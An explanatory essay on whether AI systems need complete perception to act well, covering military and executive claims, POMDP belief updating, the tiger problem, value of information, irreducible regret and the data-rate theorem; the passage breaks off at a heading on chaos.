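# Incomplete sensing and decision error in AI systems: does acting well require a complete picture of the world?

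## What is the claim that an AI system needs a complete picture of the world?

An AI system that acts, such as one that steers a car or books flights, rarely has all the information that matters. Some executives and military planners see this as a basic defect. They argue that a system with gaps in its data will form false beliefs and act on them, so an advanced system must perceive the world completely and in real time. The idea has a long history in military planning and has more recently appeared in arguments over how much data governments and companies should gather for AI.

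### Sensing, believing, choosing, acting

A self-driving car on a street of parked vehicles takes readings from its cameras and radar. Software combines the readings into an estimate of where everything is and how it is moving, a planner picks a speed and a path, and the brakes and steering carry them out. By then the car has moved and its view is slightly different, and the cycle repeats many times a second. Chip.pl's *Fizyczne AI 2.0. Brakujące ogniwo w świecie robotów* (2026), a Polish trade-press article on robots, describes much the same loop, including how the machine's movement changes the world and so produces the next set of observations. This means that a car whose view is blocked by a van can creep forward until it sees past it.

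Suppose a tall van is parked just before a crossing, and a child may or may not be waiting behind it. The *state* is everything about the world at a given moment that affects the outcome of an action, including where the child is, how fast the car is going and how well its tyres grip. What the van is carrying is probably not part of the state. An *observation* is what reaches the system about the state, through a sensor, a database, a tool or a message. A *belief* is the set of probabilities that the system assigns, explicitly or in effect, to the possible states after its observations. Many systems never write a probability down, but a car that slows to a crawl beside the van behaves as though there is a real chance that the child is there, whatever its software computes.

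The camera's image of the van is the same whether or not the child is behind it, so no analysis of that image can tell the two cases apart. This is an example of *partial observability*, in which different states can produce the same observations.

Readings can also be wrong. *Sensor noise* is random error, such as a radar distance that is a few centimetres too long on one reading and too short on the next. *Sensor bias* is consistent error in one direction, as when a knocked radar places every object half a metre too far away. Averaging many readings reduces noise but not bias. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions in which engineers trained a model and those in which it now works, as when software trained on dry streets is used in snow. The model can then misinterpret the readings and form a wrong belief even if every sensor is working perfectly.

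### The argument, and three strengths of it

Set out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. A system's actions follow its beliefs.
2. Gaps and errors in its data make its beliefs false.
3. More capable systems act faster and on a larger scale, so their false beliefs cost more.
4. Therefore such systems need comprehensive, current perception.

Step 1 is hard to dispute, and ordinary engineering experience supports step 2. As Chip.pl puts it, a reasoning system is only as good as the state estimate it relies on, and even a flawless reasoner will confidently reach wrong conclusions if its observations are incomplete or distorted. *When AI Fails, What Actually Failed?* (Santoro, 2026) gives a recent example. In February 2026, a US missile struck a girls' school in Minab, Iran, and killed 165 people. By Santoro's account, a preliminary military investigation traced the strike to an intelligence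 database that listed the school as a military facility, an entry that had been wrong for at least a decade. Santoro argues that a human operator consulting the same database would have made the same mistake.

But step 2 runs two different things together. The Minab database was not blank where the school stood. It held a definite entry, and the entry was wrong. The pavement behind the van is a gap, and a car that gives a one-in-fifty chance to a child being there believes nothing false. It is unsure, as it should be, and it can slow down. The false belief arrives only if the software treats "no child seen" as "no child". So a gap produces a false belief by way of how the system handles the gap, and the argument is silent about that. (Being rightly unsure has its own price, since on most days the car slows for nobody. How to calculate that price is the next section's subject.)

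Step 3 is sound up to a point, since a flaw in software that runs in ten thousand cars is present in all of them at once. But speed and scale make every kind of mistake more harmful, including mistakes made with good information. Besides Minab, Santoro describes a second military case that researchers have warned of, in which a targeting system correctly observes combatants using a civilian vehicle once, then wrongly infers that all similar vehicles are legitimate targets. Sharper cameras wouldn't correct that inference, and they would help the system find more of the vehicles. Step 3 is therefore a reason to want fewer errors of all kinds, but it is a reason to want complete perception only if missing information causes most of the errors.

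The conclusion can also be read in at least three ways, and much of the disagreement about it comes from people defending one reading and attacking another.

The claim can mean that a complete picture is sufficient, so a system that can observe the full state of the world will act well. Evidence for this would be a failing system that stops failing when it is given the missing facts, with its reasoning unchanged. Failures by systems that already had every relevant fact count against the claim, as do cases where several competent decision-makers share all the facts and some still choose badly.

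*Complete is necessary.* On this version of the claim, a system cannot act well unless it sees the full state. If that is meant to apply to every system, one that reliably acts well on a partial view would refute it. A defender can reply that the system saw everything that mattered for its task, and sometimes that will be true. But if defenders give this reply to every counterexample, "complete" comes to mean "whatever turned out to be sufficient", and the claim can no longer be tested. The standard for "acting well" must be set in advance for the same reason. If it means "as well as someone who sees everything", the claim is close to true by definition wherever a hidden fact would change the best choice. The claim can be tested against a standard such as "safely enough to be allowed on the road". Good evidence for it would then be a task in which acting on the full view meets the safety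 standard but no way of acting on the partial view does.

One version of the claim is that adding an observation usually improves decisions. Testing this means comparing the same system with and without the extra sensor over many cases. A single case where the sensor did harm is little evidence against a claim about what usually happens, though a regular pattern of such cases would count. The choice of failures to compare also matters. Chip.pl separates hard cases from cases that the system has observed poorly, and extra sensing is a direct remedy only for poor observation.

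The claim that *more usually helps* is by far the easiest of the three to believe, but it lends almost no support to the other two. For example, a second mirror helps a driver, but that doesn't mean a driver has to see in every direction.

### The generals

The military version of this claim is older than modern AI. As US commander in Vietnam, General William Westmoreland led forces that spent years failing to find an enemy hidden in jungle. In 1969, soon after leaving that command, he predicted battlefields under round-the-clock surveillance in "real or near real time" (quoted in Feuer, 2019, *When Looks Can Kill*).

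By the 1990s the idea was known as "dominant battlespace knowledge", and Admiral William Owens, then Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, was backing it. *Dominant Battlespace Knowledge* (Libicki and Johnson, 1995) collected essays on it for the National Defense University. In the foreword, the university's president wrote that new sensors might let US forces "see almost everything worth seeing in real or near-real time". Owens's introduction describes a chain much like the loop in the self-driving car. Sensors provide awareness of what is happening across a wide area; computing and communications turn that awareness into understanding and then into assignments; precise weapons carry out the assignments; and sensors report the effects, which improves the next action. Owens expected this to produce "near perfect" matching of missions to forces.

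That sounds like *complete is enough*, but Owens drew back from it when he answered his critics. He conceded that commanders would never understand a battlefield perfectly, and wrote in *The Emerging U.S. System-of-Systems* (1996) that the new system "does not offer omniscience or omnipotence". Being less confused than the opponent was what counted. This is a competitive form of *more usually helps*, and it is much easier to defend. Readers did not always take him to be making this weaker claim, and he may not have kept to it himself. Publishers Weekly's review of his later book, *Lifting the Fog of War*, describes him as optimistic about eliminating "fog and friction" from war.

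Martin Libicki, who co-edited the 1995 volume, raised a harder difficulty in his own chapter, which was how much an observer can know from seeing something. A tank where no tank should be reveals its owner's intentions, but a pickup truck does not. A sensor might find the truck from a great distance, but Libicki thought no plausible wide-area sensor could determine whether the people inside were armed and hostile. This undercuts the step from "our sensors cover everything" to "we have the complete picture", which the military version of the claim needed. Strictly, it does not refute *complete is enough*, since the intentions of the people in the truck are part of the state.

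Other critics attacked *complete is enough* directly. A columnist in MIT Technology Review (2001) pointed to financial traders, who share near-perfect data on their markets and still reach opposite conclusions, with a seller for every buyer. The example shows that shared information does not determine a single best action for everyone, but it does not show that any trader chose badly. A pension fund that sells shares to pay retirees and a young saver who buys them can both be acting well, because they want different things.

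Lieutenant General H. R. McMaster appealed instead to experience in *Thinking clearly about the future of warfare* (2015). He described the dominant assumption of the 1990s as the belief that near-perfect intelligence would make operations precise and victory rapid, and in Afghanistan and Iraq the plans built on that kind of thinking did not anticipate how enemies would adapt. The two wars are an unclear test of *complete is enough*, since US forces never had anything like a complete picture in either. They are better evidence of what happens when people plan as if they will have one. So is a US war game of October 2020, in which the opposing team, in General John Hyten's words, "ran rings around" a team using the Pentagon's new concept for joint warfare. Hyten blamed the assumption that US forces could dominate in information as they had in 1991. *Confronting Chaos* (2021), from the Washington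 defence think-tank CNAS, concludes that the Pentagon should give up on connecting every sensor to every shooter and aim to connect enough of them, because it expects an enemy to disrupt the network.

The hope still returns about once a decade, and a contributor to Small Wars Journal called it the "vampire fallacy" because nobody can kill it. Its latest form relies on AI. *Deep Sensing?*, a hostile piece in the newsletter Spoils of War, describes a US Army project that sends satellite images to a ground station and then to AI software that identifies targets within seconds. Christine Wormuth, then Army Secretary, said the aim was to sense farther and more persistently than the enemy, which is the same competitive claim that Owens had fallen back on.

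### The executives

Larry Ellison, co-founder and chairman of the database company Oracle, made the civilian case on 12 February 2025, speaking with the former British prime minister Tony Blair at the World Governments Summit in Dubai. He said that governments hold huge amounts of data on their countries, but that it is scattered over some 3,000 databases. *Larry Ellison wants the U.S. to ‘unify all the national data’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that his remedy was to put all of it into one database that an AI model can easily use "and then ask whatever question you like". The organisers' release, *Oracle CTO* (World Governments Summit, 2025), reports that he asked for "comprehensive data for context". For farming, that would mean data on all of a country's farms along with its utilities, borders and climate; for health, it would include patients' genomes.

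The passage that The Sociable quotes comes closest to claiming that a complete picture is enough. Ellison said that once the data is unified, the model "has all the information it needs" to answer the question and recommend an action. This assumes that pooled government records contain all that information and that a model given them will recommend the right action, and both assumptions are contestable. Records contain what officials entered at the time. The listing of the Minab school was also a government record, and moving it into a bigger database would not have corrected it unless something else there contradicted it and a person or program noticed.

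Ellison also has a commercial interest, because the model would ideally be Oracle's own, as eWeek's *Ellison Thinks US Should Let Oracle AI Study All National Data* pointed out. Apart from its effect on the quality of decisions, a single store of everything creates a security risk. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that it could embolden hackers, two months after US officials had linked a breach of the Treasury to the Chinese government.

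Jake Loosararian, chief executive of Gecko Robotics, is probably the clearest spokesman for *complete is necessary*. His company's wall-climbing robots inspect boilers, pipelines and ship hulls. In the World Economic Forum's January 2025 article *How to ensure AI's outcomes are no longer 'subject to available data'*, he describes how industry usually gathers data on such structures. A worker hangs from a rope and takes single readings by hand, every few feet, while a robot can take millions. It is easy to believe that the robot will find thin metal that the worker missed, so his argument starts from a convincing example of *more usually helps*.

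A year later, Loosararian (2026), in *Why data, not code, is fuelling the AI revolution*, made a broader claim. He wrote that "Intelligence demands visibility" and that AI is failing because companies ask it to operate with "an incomplete view of the physical world". His main evidence is a figure he credits to MIT, that 95% of AI pilots fail. Five months earlier, in *AI’s dirty secret*, Loosararian (2025) had used the figure more narrowly, writing that 95% of *generative* AI pilots had produced no return on investment. A pilot can fail to make money because the data were poor, because the staff ignored the tool, or because it solved a problem nobody had. The figure does not distinguish between these causes, and blaming weak data is Loosararian's own interpretation. He is open about his commercial interest, and the 2025 article ends with an offer to bring customers ten times more data with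 Gecko's robots and sensors.

The best-known slogan on the other side, that the right data matters more than the quantity, also comes from a sensor company. Luca Verre runs Prophesee, which develops vision sensors modelled on the eye and brain, according to its World Economic Forum profile. In the Forum's *The key to safety in autonomous vehicles is the right data*, he writes that a self-driving car may carry a dozen or more sensors producing tens of gigabits a second. Most of them take measurements at fixed intervals regardless of what is happening, so they record the same empty road repeatedly and miss what happens between frames. "Too much data is the bottleneck," he writes, because a car cannot act on data it has not processed in time. The cells of the human eye report mainly when something changes, and Verre wants cameras built on that principle.

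Verre's point holds even though it comes in a sales pitch, and engineers who combine readings from many sensors make a similar one. Design World's *What is multimodal sensing in physical AI?* says that using cameras, lidar (laser ranging) and touch together gives "more complete" awareness, then adds that the key is to combine only the relevant inputs. But somebody has to decide what is relevant before the system looks, and that decision can be wrong. For example, a sensor that reports only changes gives a stationary car almost no information about a child standing still in front of it. Verre objects to the idea that a complete set of measurements is enough, and to the belief that measurements alone amount to a picture. He does not object to more sensing as such, since one advantage he claims for his approach is that a car could carry more cameras.

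### Learning from rich perception is a different claim

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for years, and Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who co-founded World Labs, make a claim about training that is easy to confuse with Ellison and Loosararian's position. Both hold that AI cannot reach anything like human understanding by learning from text alone, and that it must learn from video, space and physical interaction, as animals do. The confusion starts with the word "data". Santoro notes that it can mean either the collection engineers use to build a model or the inputs the finished model receives while it works, and that the two call for different remedies. A speaker named Verghese distinguished them in remarks on self-driving cars, which Future Transport-News reported under a headline about Waymo. He said that understanding the context comes from "good sensing first" and then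 from a lot of training on examples.

LeCun and Li's claims about training don't imply that an AI system needs a complete picture of the world when it acts, and may even count against that idea. A model that has learned how the physical world behaves can fill in part of what its sensors miss, and LeCun's proposed design uses a learned world model to do this. Similarly, a driver with years of practice on residential streets brakes when a ball rolls out from behind a van, before any child comes into view.

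## How much does a decision lose when part of the world is hidden?

A driver sees a ball roll out from behind a van and brakes, though no child is visible. The ball raises the probability that a child is following, which makes braking the better choice. Decision theorists separate updating a belief from choosing an action based on it, which lets them calculate how much worse the driver's choices are, on average, than those of someone who could see through the van.

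### Updating a belief about a hidden state

The standard model is the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. It comes from operations research, and Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, set it out for AI researchers. A POMDP has six parts:

- a set of possible states;
- a set of actions;
- transition probabilities T(s, a, s′), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′;
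- rewards R(s, a), the immediate gain or loss from taking action a in state s;
- a set of possible observations;
- observation probabilities O(s′, a, o), the chance of receiving observation o once action a has led to state s′.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the action, so knowing the earlier history doesn't help predict it if both are known. The aim is to collect as much reward as possible over time, usually with later rewards counting somewhat less than earlier ones.

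The system never observes the state itself, so it keeps a belief b, where b(s) is the probability it gives to state s. After taking action a and receiving observation o, it updates this belief. To find the new probability of a state s′, it first calculates how likely the action was to lead there. Several earlier states may lead to s′, so it adds up the probabilities of reaching s′ from each one, weighted by how likely that earlier state was: Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s).

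Then it applies Bayes' rule. The probability of a hypothesis after some evidence is proportional to its probability beforehand, multiplied by the probability of that evidence if the hypothesis is true. The hypothesis here is that the state is now s′ and the evidence is o, so the system multiplies its sum by O(s′, a, o). It does this for every state and divides by the total, which is the overall probability of receiving o, so that the new probabilities add up to one:

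b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

Kaelbling and colleagues describe a robot in a row of four squares, whose goal is the third. The other three squares look identical. When the robot tries to move east, it succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise moves west, but it stays put if a move would take it off the end of the row. It starts by assigning a probability of one third to each of the three non-goal squares. After it moves east and does not see the goal, the probabilities are 0.10 for the first square, 0.45 for the second and 0.45 for the fourth. After another move east, still with no goal in sight, the probability of the fourth square rises to 0.74. The robot has received the same reading twice, but it has a fair idea of where it is because it takes into account its moves and what it would probably have seen if it had started elsewhere.

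A belief computed this way contains all the information from past actions and observations that is relevant to the present state, so the system gains nothing by also storing the old readings. This holds only if the transition and observation probabilities are correct. A robot whose model leaves out wheel slip would compute the wrong belief even from accurate readings.

Kaelbling and colleagues reject, as a general method, acting as though the most probable state were true. Keeping only that state saves effort, but a system has to know how unsure it is to know when to gather more information. In their model, any action may change the world and may also bring information, so there is no special category of action for looking. For example, a robot that drives forward and crashes learns that it was in a dead end.

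### The tiger problem

In the paper's best-known example, an agent stands in front of two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. The agent gains 10 points for opening the safe door and loses 100 for opening the tiger's door. It can also listen, at a loss of 1 point each time, and it hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time.

With no information, either door is equally likely to be safe, so opening one is worth (10 − 100) ÷ 2 = −45 on average. If the agent hears the tiger on the left once, the right-hand door is safe with probability 0.85, and opening it is worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 on average. If the agent hears the tiger on the left a second time, Bayes' rule raises that probability to 0.85² ÷ (0.85² + 0.15²), or about 0.97, and opening the right-hand door has a positive expected value.

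| What the agent has heard | Chance that the better door is safe | Average result of opening it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | −45 |
| One hearing | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| Two hearings that agree | 0.97 | +6.7 |
| Three hearings that agree | 0.995 | +9.4 |
| Full sight of the tiger | 1 | +10 |

At 85% the agent is fairly confident and has reasoned correctly, but it still should not open a door. With only one decision left, opening a door is better than listening only if the agent is more than 90% sure where the tiger is. The threshold is that high because the penalty for finding the tiger is large. If the tiger did only 10 points of harm, opening a door at random would break even on average, which is better than losing a point to listen. How much an agent needs to know depends on the stakes, and it can need to know very little even when half of the relevant world is hidden.

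In the full problem the game starts again after each opening, with the tiger at random behind one of the two doors. Kaelbling and colleagues found that the best long-run rule is to keep listening until the tiger has sounded twice more on one side than on the other. (They could compute this exactly because the problem is tiny, and exact solutions quickly become impractical for larger ones.)

Two hearings agree about three times in four, so an agent that follows the best rule listens 2.7 times on average before it opens a door. It gains an average of 6.7 points from opening the door and loses 2.7 from listening, which leaves about 4 points per tiger. An agent that could see the tiger would earn 10. The sighted agent also opens a door at every step, so it averages 10 points a step, while the listening agent averages about 1.1. Roughly four-fifths of that gap comes from doors the agent could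 have opened while it was listening, and only about a tenth comes from opening the tiger's door.

Similarly, a cautious car with a poor view may avoid hitting anyone but drive frustratingly slowly. Delay also affects how sure the agent should be before it acts. If it faced only one pair of doors and had nothing to do afterwards, then by the same arithmetic it should wait for a lead of three hearings instead of two.

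The agent's results worsen quickly as its hearing becomes less accurate. When Kaelbling and colleagues cut the accuracy from 85% to 65%, the best rule was to wait until the tiger had been heard five more times on one side than on the other. That takes about fifteen hearings on average, so the penalties for listening add up to more than the reward behind the safe door. The agent continues only because it has no way to leave and would incur an even larger total penalty by listening forever.

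### What an extra observation is worth

The *value of information* is how much the expected result of a decision improves when the agent can make an observation before choosing. In the tiger problem, an agent that must open a door immediately has an expected score of −45 if it hasn't listened and −6.5 if it has listened once, so listening once is worth 38.5 points.

If the agent can also walk away from the doors and score nothing, it should do so without any hearing. It should also walk away after one hearing, because opening a door would then score −6.5 on average, so a single hearing adds no value. Two hearings add about 5 points, because they agree three-quarters of the time and opening a door then earns 6.7 on average. Listening twice deducts only 2 points, so the pair is worthwhile even though one hearing alone is not. An observation has value only if some possible reading would change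 what the decision-maker does. One therefore can't judge a sensor by how much it reduces uncertainty, since the first hearing raises the agent's confidence from 50% to 85% but changes no decision by itself.

A free observation cannot have negative value for an ideal decision-maker facing a fixed world. Whatever she observes, she can still take the action she would have taken without the observation, so her best action for each possible reading is at least as good as that one. Her average result over all possible readings therefore cannot be worse than it would have been without the observation.

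The statistician David Blackwell built a much more general theory around this idea in *Comparison of Experiments* (1951). He defines an "experiment" as any procedure whose results depend, with some randomness, on the state of the world, so taking a sensor reading counts. One experiment is *more informative* than another if, in every decision problem, a person with the first can match any pattern of expected losses that a person with the second could achieve. Checking this directly would mean considering every possible decision problem.

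He compared it with a relation that is easier to check. Sometimes a person who has the results of one experiment can perfectly imitate the results of another by adding random noise, without knowing the true state. For example, an agent with 85% hearing could imitate 65% hearing by reversing two in every seven of its reports, chosen at random. So 85% hearing must be at least as good for every decision, whatever the rewards, because the agent could always add this noise and then choose as the other agent would.

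In 1951 Blackwell proved that if one experiment can be used to imitate another, it is also more informative than the other. He proved the converse only where the world has two possible states, and left the general case open. Sherman and Stein then proved the converse for experiments with a finite number of outcomes. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) gave a new proof that removed that restriction. The equivalence of the two relations is now called Blackwell's theorem.

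An extra observation is a simple example, since an agent with a camera and a radar can imitate an agent with only a camera by ignoring the radar readings. Blackwell's 1951 paper also shows that if one radar is better than another in this imitation sense, it remains better after a camera is added to both, provided that the camera's errors are independent of the radars' errors. Thick fog that degrades both camera and radar would violate that condition.

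Many pairs of sensors cannot be ranked by how much of the picture they give until somebody specifies what they are for. Suppose one detector never misses a child behind the van but raises a false alarm half the time when nobody is there, while another never raises a false alarm but misses half the children. Neither can imitate the other. A designer who mainly wants to avoid hitting anyone should choose the first, but one who mainly wants to avoid needless stops, say for a warehouse robot that meets only boxes, might choose the second.

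This strongly supports the claim that more observation usually helps, since an ideal decision-maker can't expect to do worse with more of it. It supports the executives less than they might like, though, because the gain may be zero, as with the agent that walks away after one hearing. The guarantee also holds only if the decision-maker has the right probabilities, computes the best action from them, and spends no money or time on the observation, and if nobody else behaves differently because she has it. Real systems often fail to meet one of these conditions, and then an extra observation can do harm.

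### When hidden facts cost nothing

Suppose a car is approaching a red light, and a van is parked just beyond the stop line. The car can't detect whether a child is behind the van, but for the next half-minute this doesn't affect its decision, because it should stop at the line either way.

*Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* (Meng, Austin and Achim, 2026) defines *irreducible regret* as the loss that remains even when a system uses its observations perfectly. It is the lowest expected cost achievable with those observations, minus the expected cost of choosing the best action with the true state known each time. Irreducible regret is zero exactly when, given what the system has observed, one action is best in every state that remains possible (leaving aside states of probability zero). The system doesn't need to know which of those states it is in.

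With only two actions there is a simple formula. Let d be the cost of the first action minus the cost of the second, which varies with the state, and let E mean the average over the states that remain possible, weighted by the system's belief. Then

irreducible regret = ½ (E|d| − |E d|)

The formula follows from writing the smaller of two numbers u and v as ½ (u + v − |u − v|). Here u and v are the costs of the two actions, and d is their difference. A system that sees only its observations has to average each action's cost before choosing the smaller average, so its expected cost is ½ (E u + E v − |E d|). A system that sees the state takes the smaller cost every time, so its expected cost is ½ (E u + E v − E|d|). Subtracting the second from the first gives the regret, ½ (E|d| − |E d|). If d has the same sign in every possible state, so that the same action is always better, E|d| and |E d|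 are equal and the regret is zero.

The tiger problem provides a check on the formula. If the tiger is on the left, opening the left door loses 100 points and opening the right one gains 10, so d is 100 − (−10) = 110. If the tiger is on the right, d is −110, so |d| is 110 in both cases. After the tiger is heard once on the left, E d is 110 × (0.85 − 0.15) = 77, and the regret is half of 110 − 77, or 16.5. This matches the difference between the expected score of −6.5 and the 10 points gained by knowing where the tiger is. After two hearings that agree, E d is about 103.4 and the regret is about 3.3, the difference between 6.7 and 10. With no hearing, the regret is 55.

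An equivalent formula is easier to use. For each action, we multiply the probability of each state in which it is the wrong choice by the loss from that mistake, and add the results. The irreducible regret is the smaller of the two totals. After one hearing, it is 0.15 × 110 = 16.5.

Suppose a car is passing a van that hides part of the pavement, and there is a one in fifty chance that a child will step out from behind it. Slowing down always prevents a collision but loses 1 unit to delay. Keeping up speed loses nothing if the pavement is empty and 10,000 units if a child steps out. A driver who could see behind the van would slow down only when there was a child. Compared with that driver, a car that slows down loses an extra 1 unit 98% of the time, for an expected loss of 0.98 units. A car that keeps up its speed loses an extra 9,999 units 2% of the time, for an expected loss of about 200.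 Slowing down is therefore the better choice, and the irreducible regret is 0.98 units, all of it delay.

In this example, whether acting well requires a complete picture depends on the standard for acting well. The car with the partial view can match the safety record of one that sees everything, but not its journey time. The numbers are invented, and slowing down does not always prevent a collision. But many real decisions also include an action that sacrifices little and is tolerable in every possible state.

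The available actions matter as much as the observations. After listening once, an agent that has to open a door scores 16.5 points below one with full sight, while an agent that can also walk away scores only 10 points below. An engineer who can't improve what a system observes may still be able to reduce the loss by giving the system a safe action for when it is unsure.

With more than two actions, the exact formula no longer applies, but Meng and colleagues prove a lower limit on regret for cases where one action is clearly best in one group of possible states and a different action is clearly best in another. No system can get its regret below the smaller of two products, each found by multiplying one group's probability by the smallest loss from a wrong choice in that group. Hidden facts can therefore prevent a system from performing as well as it would with full sight, however good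 its software is.

To see how often ambiguity matters, the researchers simulated an object with a hidden orientation. The system observed the object's positions on a plane and chose between two movement programs to bring the object as close as possible to a goal. In half of the cases, two mirror-image orientations fit the observed positions equally well. In the other half, an extra rotation broke the symmetry, so only one orientation was possible. Each of two test sets held 38,400 combinations of an observation history and a goal. The two orientations required different actions in only 27% of the ambiguous combinations in one set and 30% in the other. In the rest, the same action was best for both orientations, so not knowing the orientation did not make the decision worse. These percentages depend on the geometry and goals the researchers chose, so they are weak evidence of how often hidden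 facts matter on a road or in a hospital.

In a physics simulator, they also built two states whose camera images match pixel for pixel, although the objects move at different speeds and the best actions are opposite. As with the parked van, the image doesn't contain enough information to choose the right action, so retraining a system on the same single images would not help.

Meng and colleagues show that a system can choose between two actions without retaining the whole state when the cost is the squared distance from a goal on a plane. Three numbers are enough, whatever the goal. Two are the differences between the actions' average end positions along each axis, and the third is the difference between their average squared distances from a fixed point. In the simulation, a system with only these three numbers always chose the same action as one with the full probabilities. A system with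 only the average end positions chose differently in about 0.5% of cases, because the averages leave out how spread out the end positions are. For example, an action equally likely to land a metre to the left or right of the goal has the same average end position as one that always lands on the goal.

All of this assumes exact probabilities, but a system that learns from limited data has only estimates. The loss from bad estimates adds to the irreducible regret, and their sum is the total loss compared with seeing everything. The researchers trained systems to choose between two regions of partly masked radar images. With goals that were new to the system, average regret was 0.040 under the usual mask and 0.085 when they moved the mask to the left, although the images and the correct answers were the same. Some of that increase may come from lost information, because the mask now covered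 different pixels, and some probably comes from the system misusing what it could still see. The experiment does not separate these two causes, and separating them is usually harder in deployed systems.

### A simulated machine with four conditions

In *Optimal Sequential Decision-Making for Error Propagation Mitigation in Digital Twins*, Najafi and Mirzaei (2026) tried to measure how much of a system's loss comes from what it cannot observe and how much from using its observations poorly. A *digital twin* is a virtual model of a physical machine that engineers keep updating with data from the machine. Theirs has six modules in a chain, so an error in an early module spreads to the later ones.

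At any moment the twin is healthy, has a noisy sensor, has a wrong model of how the machine behaves, or has a sensor whose readings are slowly drifting. The controller can do nothing or apply one of five repairs. Each repair works on only one kind of fault and has a 40% to 80% chance of success per attempt. The controller earns 1 point per step for leaving a healthy twin alone and up to 0.9 for the right repair. It loses up to 1 point for ignoring a fault and up to 0.5 for most wrong repairs. Later points count for less, so the controller would score about 100 if the twin stayed healthy forever.

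The controller doesn't observe the condition directly. It receives a label from a classifier that recognises healthy operation and drift more than 99% of the time, and a wrong machine model about 80% of the time. A noisy sensor it recognises only 21% of the time, and almost all of the misses come through as "healthy". Najafi and Mirzaei ran each controller 1,000 times for 20 simulated seconds:

| Controller | Average score | Time spent on the wrong action |
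|---|---|---|
| Sees the true condition | 99.4 | 0% |
| Plans with a belief over all four conditions | 93.9 | 8.7% |
| Repairs after the same fault label arrives twice running | 81.6 | 21.4% |
| Ranks repairs by a weighted scoring method | 72.9 | 63.7% |
| Never intervenes | 66.6 | 100% |

The gap between the first two rows, about 5.5 points, is the loss from partial observability. The gap between the belief planner and the TOPSIS scoring method is 21 points. Najafi and Mirzaei conclude that designers would gain about four times as much by planning with uncertain beliefs as by making the classifier perfect.

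The belief planner does well because it accumulates evidence across steps. When a sensor turns noisy, most labels still read "healthy", but the planner's belief shifts gradually as occasional "noisy" labels arrive. It starts the right repair after 0.34 seconds on average, compared with 1.04 seconds for the scoring method. It also doesn't intervene when the evidence is weak. Based on immediate reward alone, doing nothing is better than the repair for a noisy sensor once the planner's estimated probability that the twin is healthy reaches about 52%.

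Much of the 21-point gain comes from comparing the belief planner with a weak method. Najafi and Mirzaei describe the scoring method as acting on hard classifications, but it also relies on hand-set weights and has to stay with each choice for half a second. The simpler rule in the table, which waits for two matching labels and then makes the standard repair, is a cleaner example of acting on a label as though it were true. Compared with that rule, planning with beliefs gains about 12 points, which is still twice the loss from partial observability, but not four times. Najafi and Mirzaei also state that the belief planner recovers about 95% of the full-sight score, but this makes the planner look better than it is, since a controller that never does anything recovers 67%.

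The ranking of the controllers mostly held when Najafi and Mirzaei varied the rewards, the success rate of repairs and the accuracy of the classifier. They also found that better recognition of noisy sensors helped most between 20% and 60% accuracy, and less after that. But it is unclear how far these results generalise, because the faults were synthetic and the researchers set the rewards and repair rates by judgement. The belief planner also used the same transition and observation probabilities that generated the simulation, an advantage that no real controller has. In the simulation, needless repairs never damaged a healthy twin, and no single mistake carried a large penalty.

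The last of these probably matters most, as the tiger problem shows. An agent that treats each hearing as the truth listens once, opens a door, and loses 3.75 points a step on average. The best rule earns 1.1 and full sight earns 10. Better planning thus adds about 5 points a step and full sight a further 9, which reverses the proportions in the simulation. When mistakes do little harm and evidence accumulates quickly, a good planner can make up for most of what it can't observe. In the tiger problem, it has to spend its time listening. The simulation is good evidence that misusing information *can* do more harm than lacking it, but hardly any evidence about which does more harm in general.

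### How many bits does control need?

The *data-rate theorem* in control engineering concerns how much information a system needs just to stay under control. Sekhar Tatikonda and Sanjoy Mitter, and separately Girish Nair and Robin Evans, proved general versions of it in the early 2000s.

Suppose a controller must keep a quantity at zero, and any error doubles at every step unless the controller corrects it. A broom balanced on a hand behaves roughly like this, since it falls faster the further it tips. At each step, a sensor measures the error and sends the controller a message of a fixed number of bits. At first, the controller knows only that the error lies somewhere in a range 8 centimetres wide.

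If no message arrives, the range of possible errors is 16 centimetres wide after one step and 32 after two. A push from the controller moves the whole range without narrowing it.

With one bit per step, the sensor can report which half of the 8-centimetre range contains the error. That half is 4 centimetres wide, and the controller pushes to bring its middle to zero. The error then doubles, which makes the range 8 centimetres wide again, so its width stays the same from step to step.

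With two bits, the sensor can report which quarter of the range the error is in. The width of the range falls from 8 centimetres to 2, then doubles to 4. It continues to halve with each full step, to 2 and then 1, so the controller can bring the error arbitrarily close to zero.

In general, R bits per step divide the range by 2 to the power R while the system doubles it, so the controller can shrink the range only if R is greater than 1. No coding scheme can avoid this limit. Over ten steps, the system would stretch the initial range by a factor of about a thousand, and a controller that receives one bit per step can receive only about a thousand different sequences of messages. Each one leads to a single sequence of pushes, and together these have to cover the whole stretched range.

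Most systems have several *modes*, which are independent patterns of motion that each grow or die away at their own rate. By the theorem, the minimum number of bits per step is the sum of log₂|λ| over the unstable modes, where λ is the factor by which a mode grows in one step. A system with modes that grow by factors of 2 and 1.5 needs just over 1 + 0.58 = 1.58 bits per step on average. If it also has a thousand modes that die away without control, they add nothing to the total, so the controller can keep the whole system stable while knowing almost nothing about most of its state.

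Stability is a low standard, however. Suppose gusts of wind add 1 centimetre of uncertainty to the error at every step. With one bit per step, the range now widens by a centimetre each time, without limit. With two bits it settles at 2 centimetres, with three at 1.33, and even an unlimited number of bits could not get it below 1. Each extra bit improves accuracy by less than the last.

The theorem applies to linear systems with known growth rates and a reliable link between sensor and controller, and traffic is not such a system. The theorem also counts only the bits that reach the controller after the relevant ones have been extracted from the raw readings. A camera may have to record millions of pixels for a computer to find the two bits that matter. The sensor must also be able to detect every mode that grows. If an unstable mode doesn't affect any reading, the controller cannot stabilize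 the system at any data rate, no matter how much information it receives about everything else.

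## Could any system have a complete picture in real time?

A controller can balance a broom with a few bits of information per step, but the generals and executives want every fact that matters, kept up to date. With enough money and engineering, an organisation could overcome some of the obstacles by buying more sensors, links and computers, but others would remain however much it spent.

### Chaos

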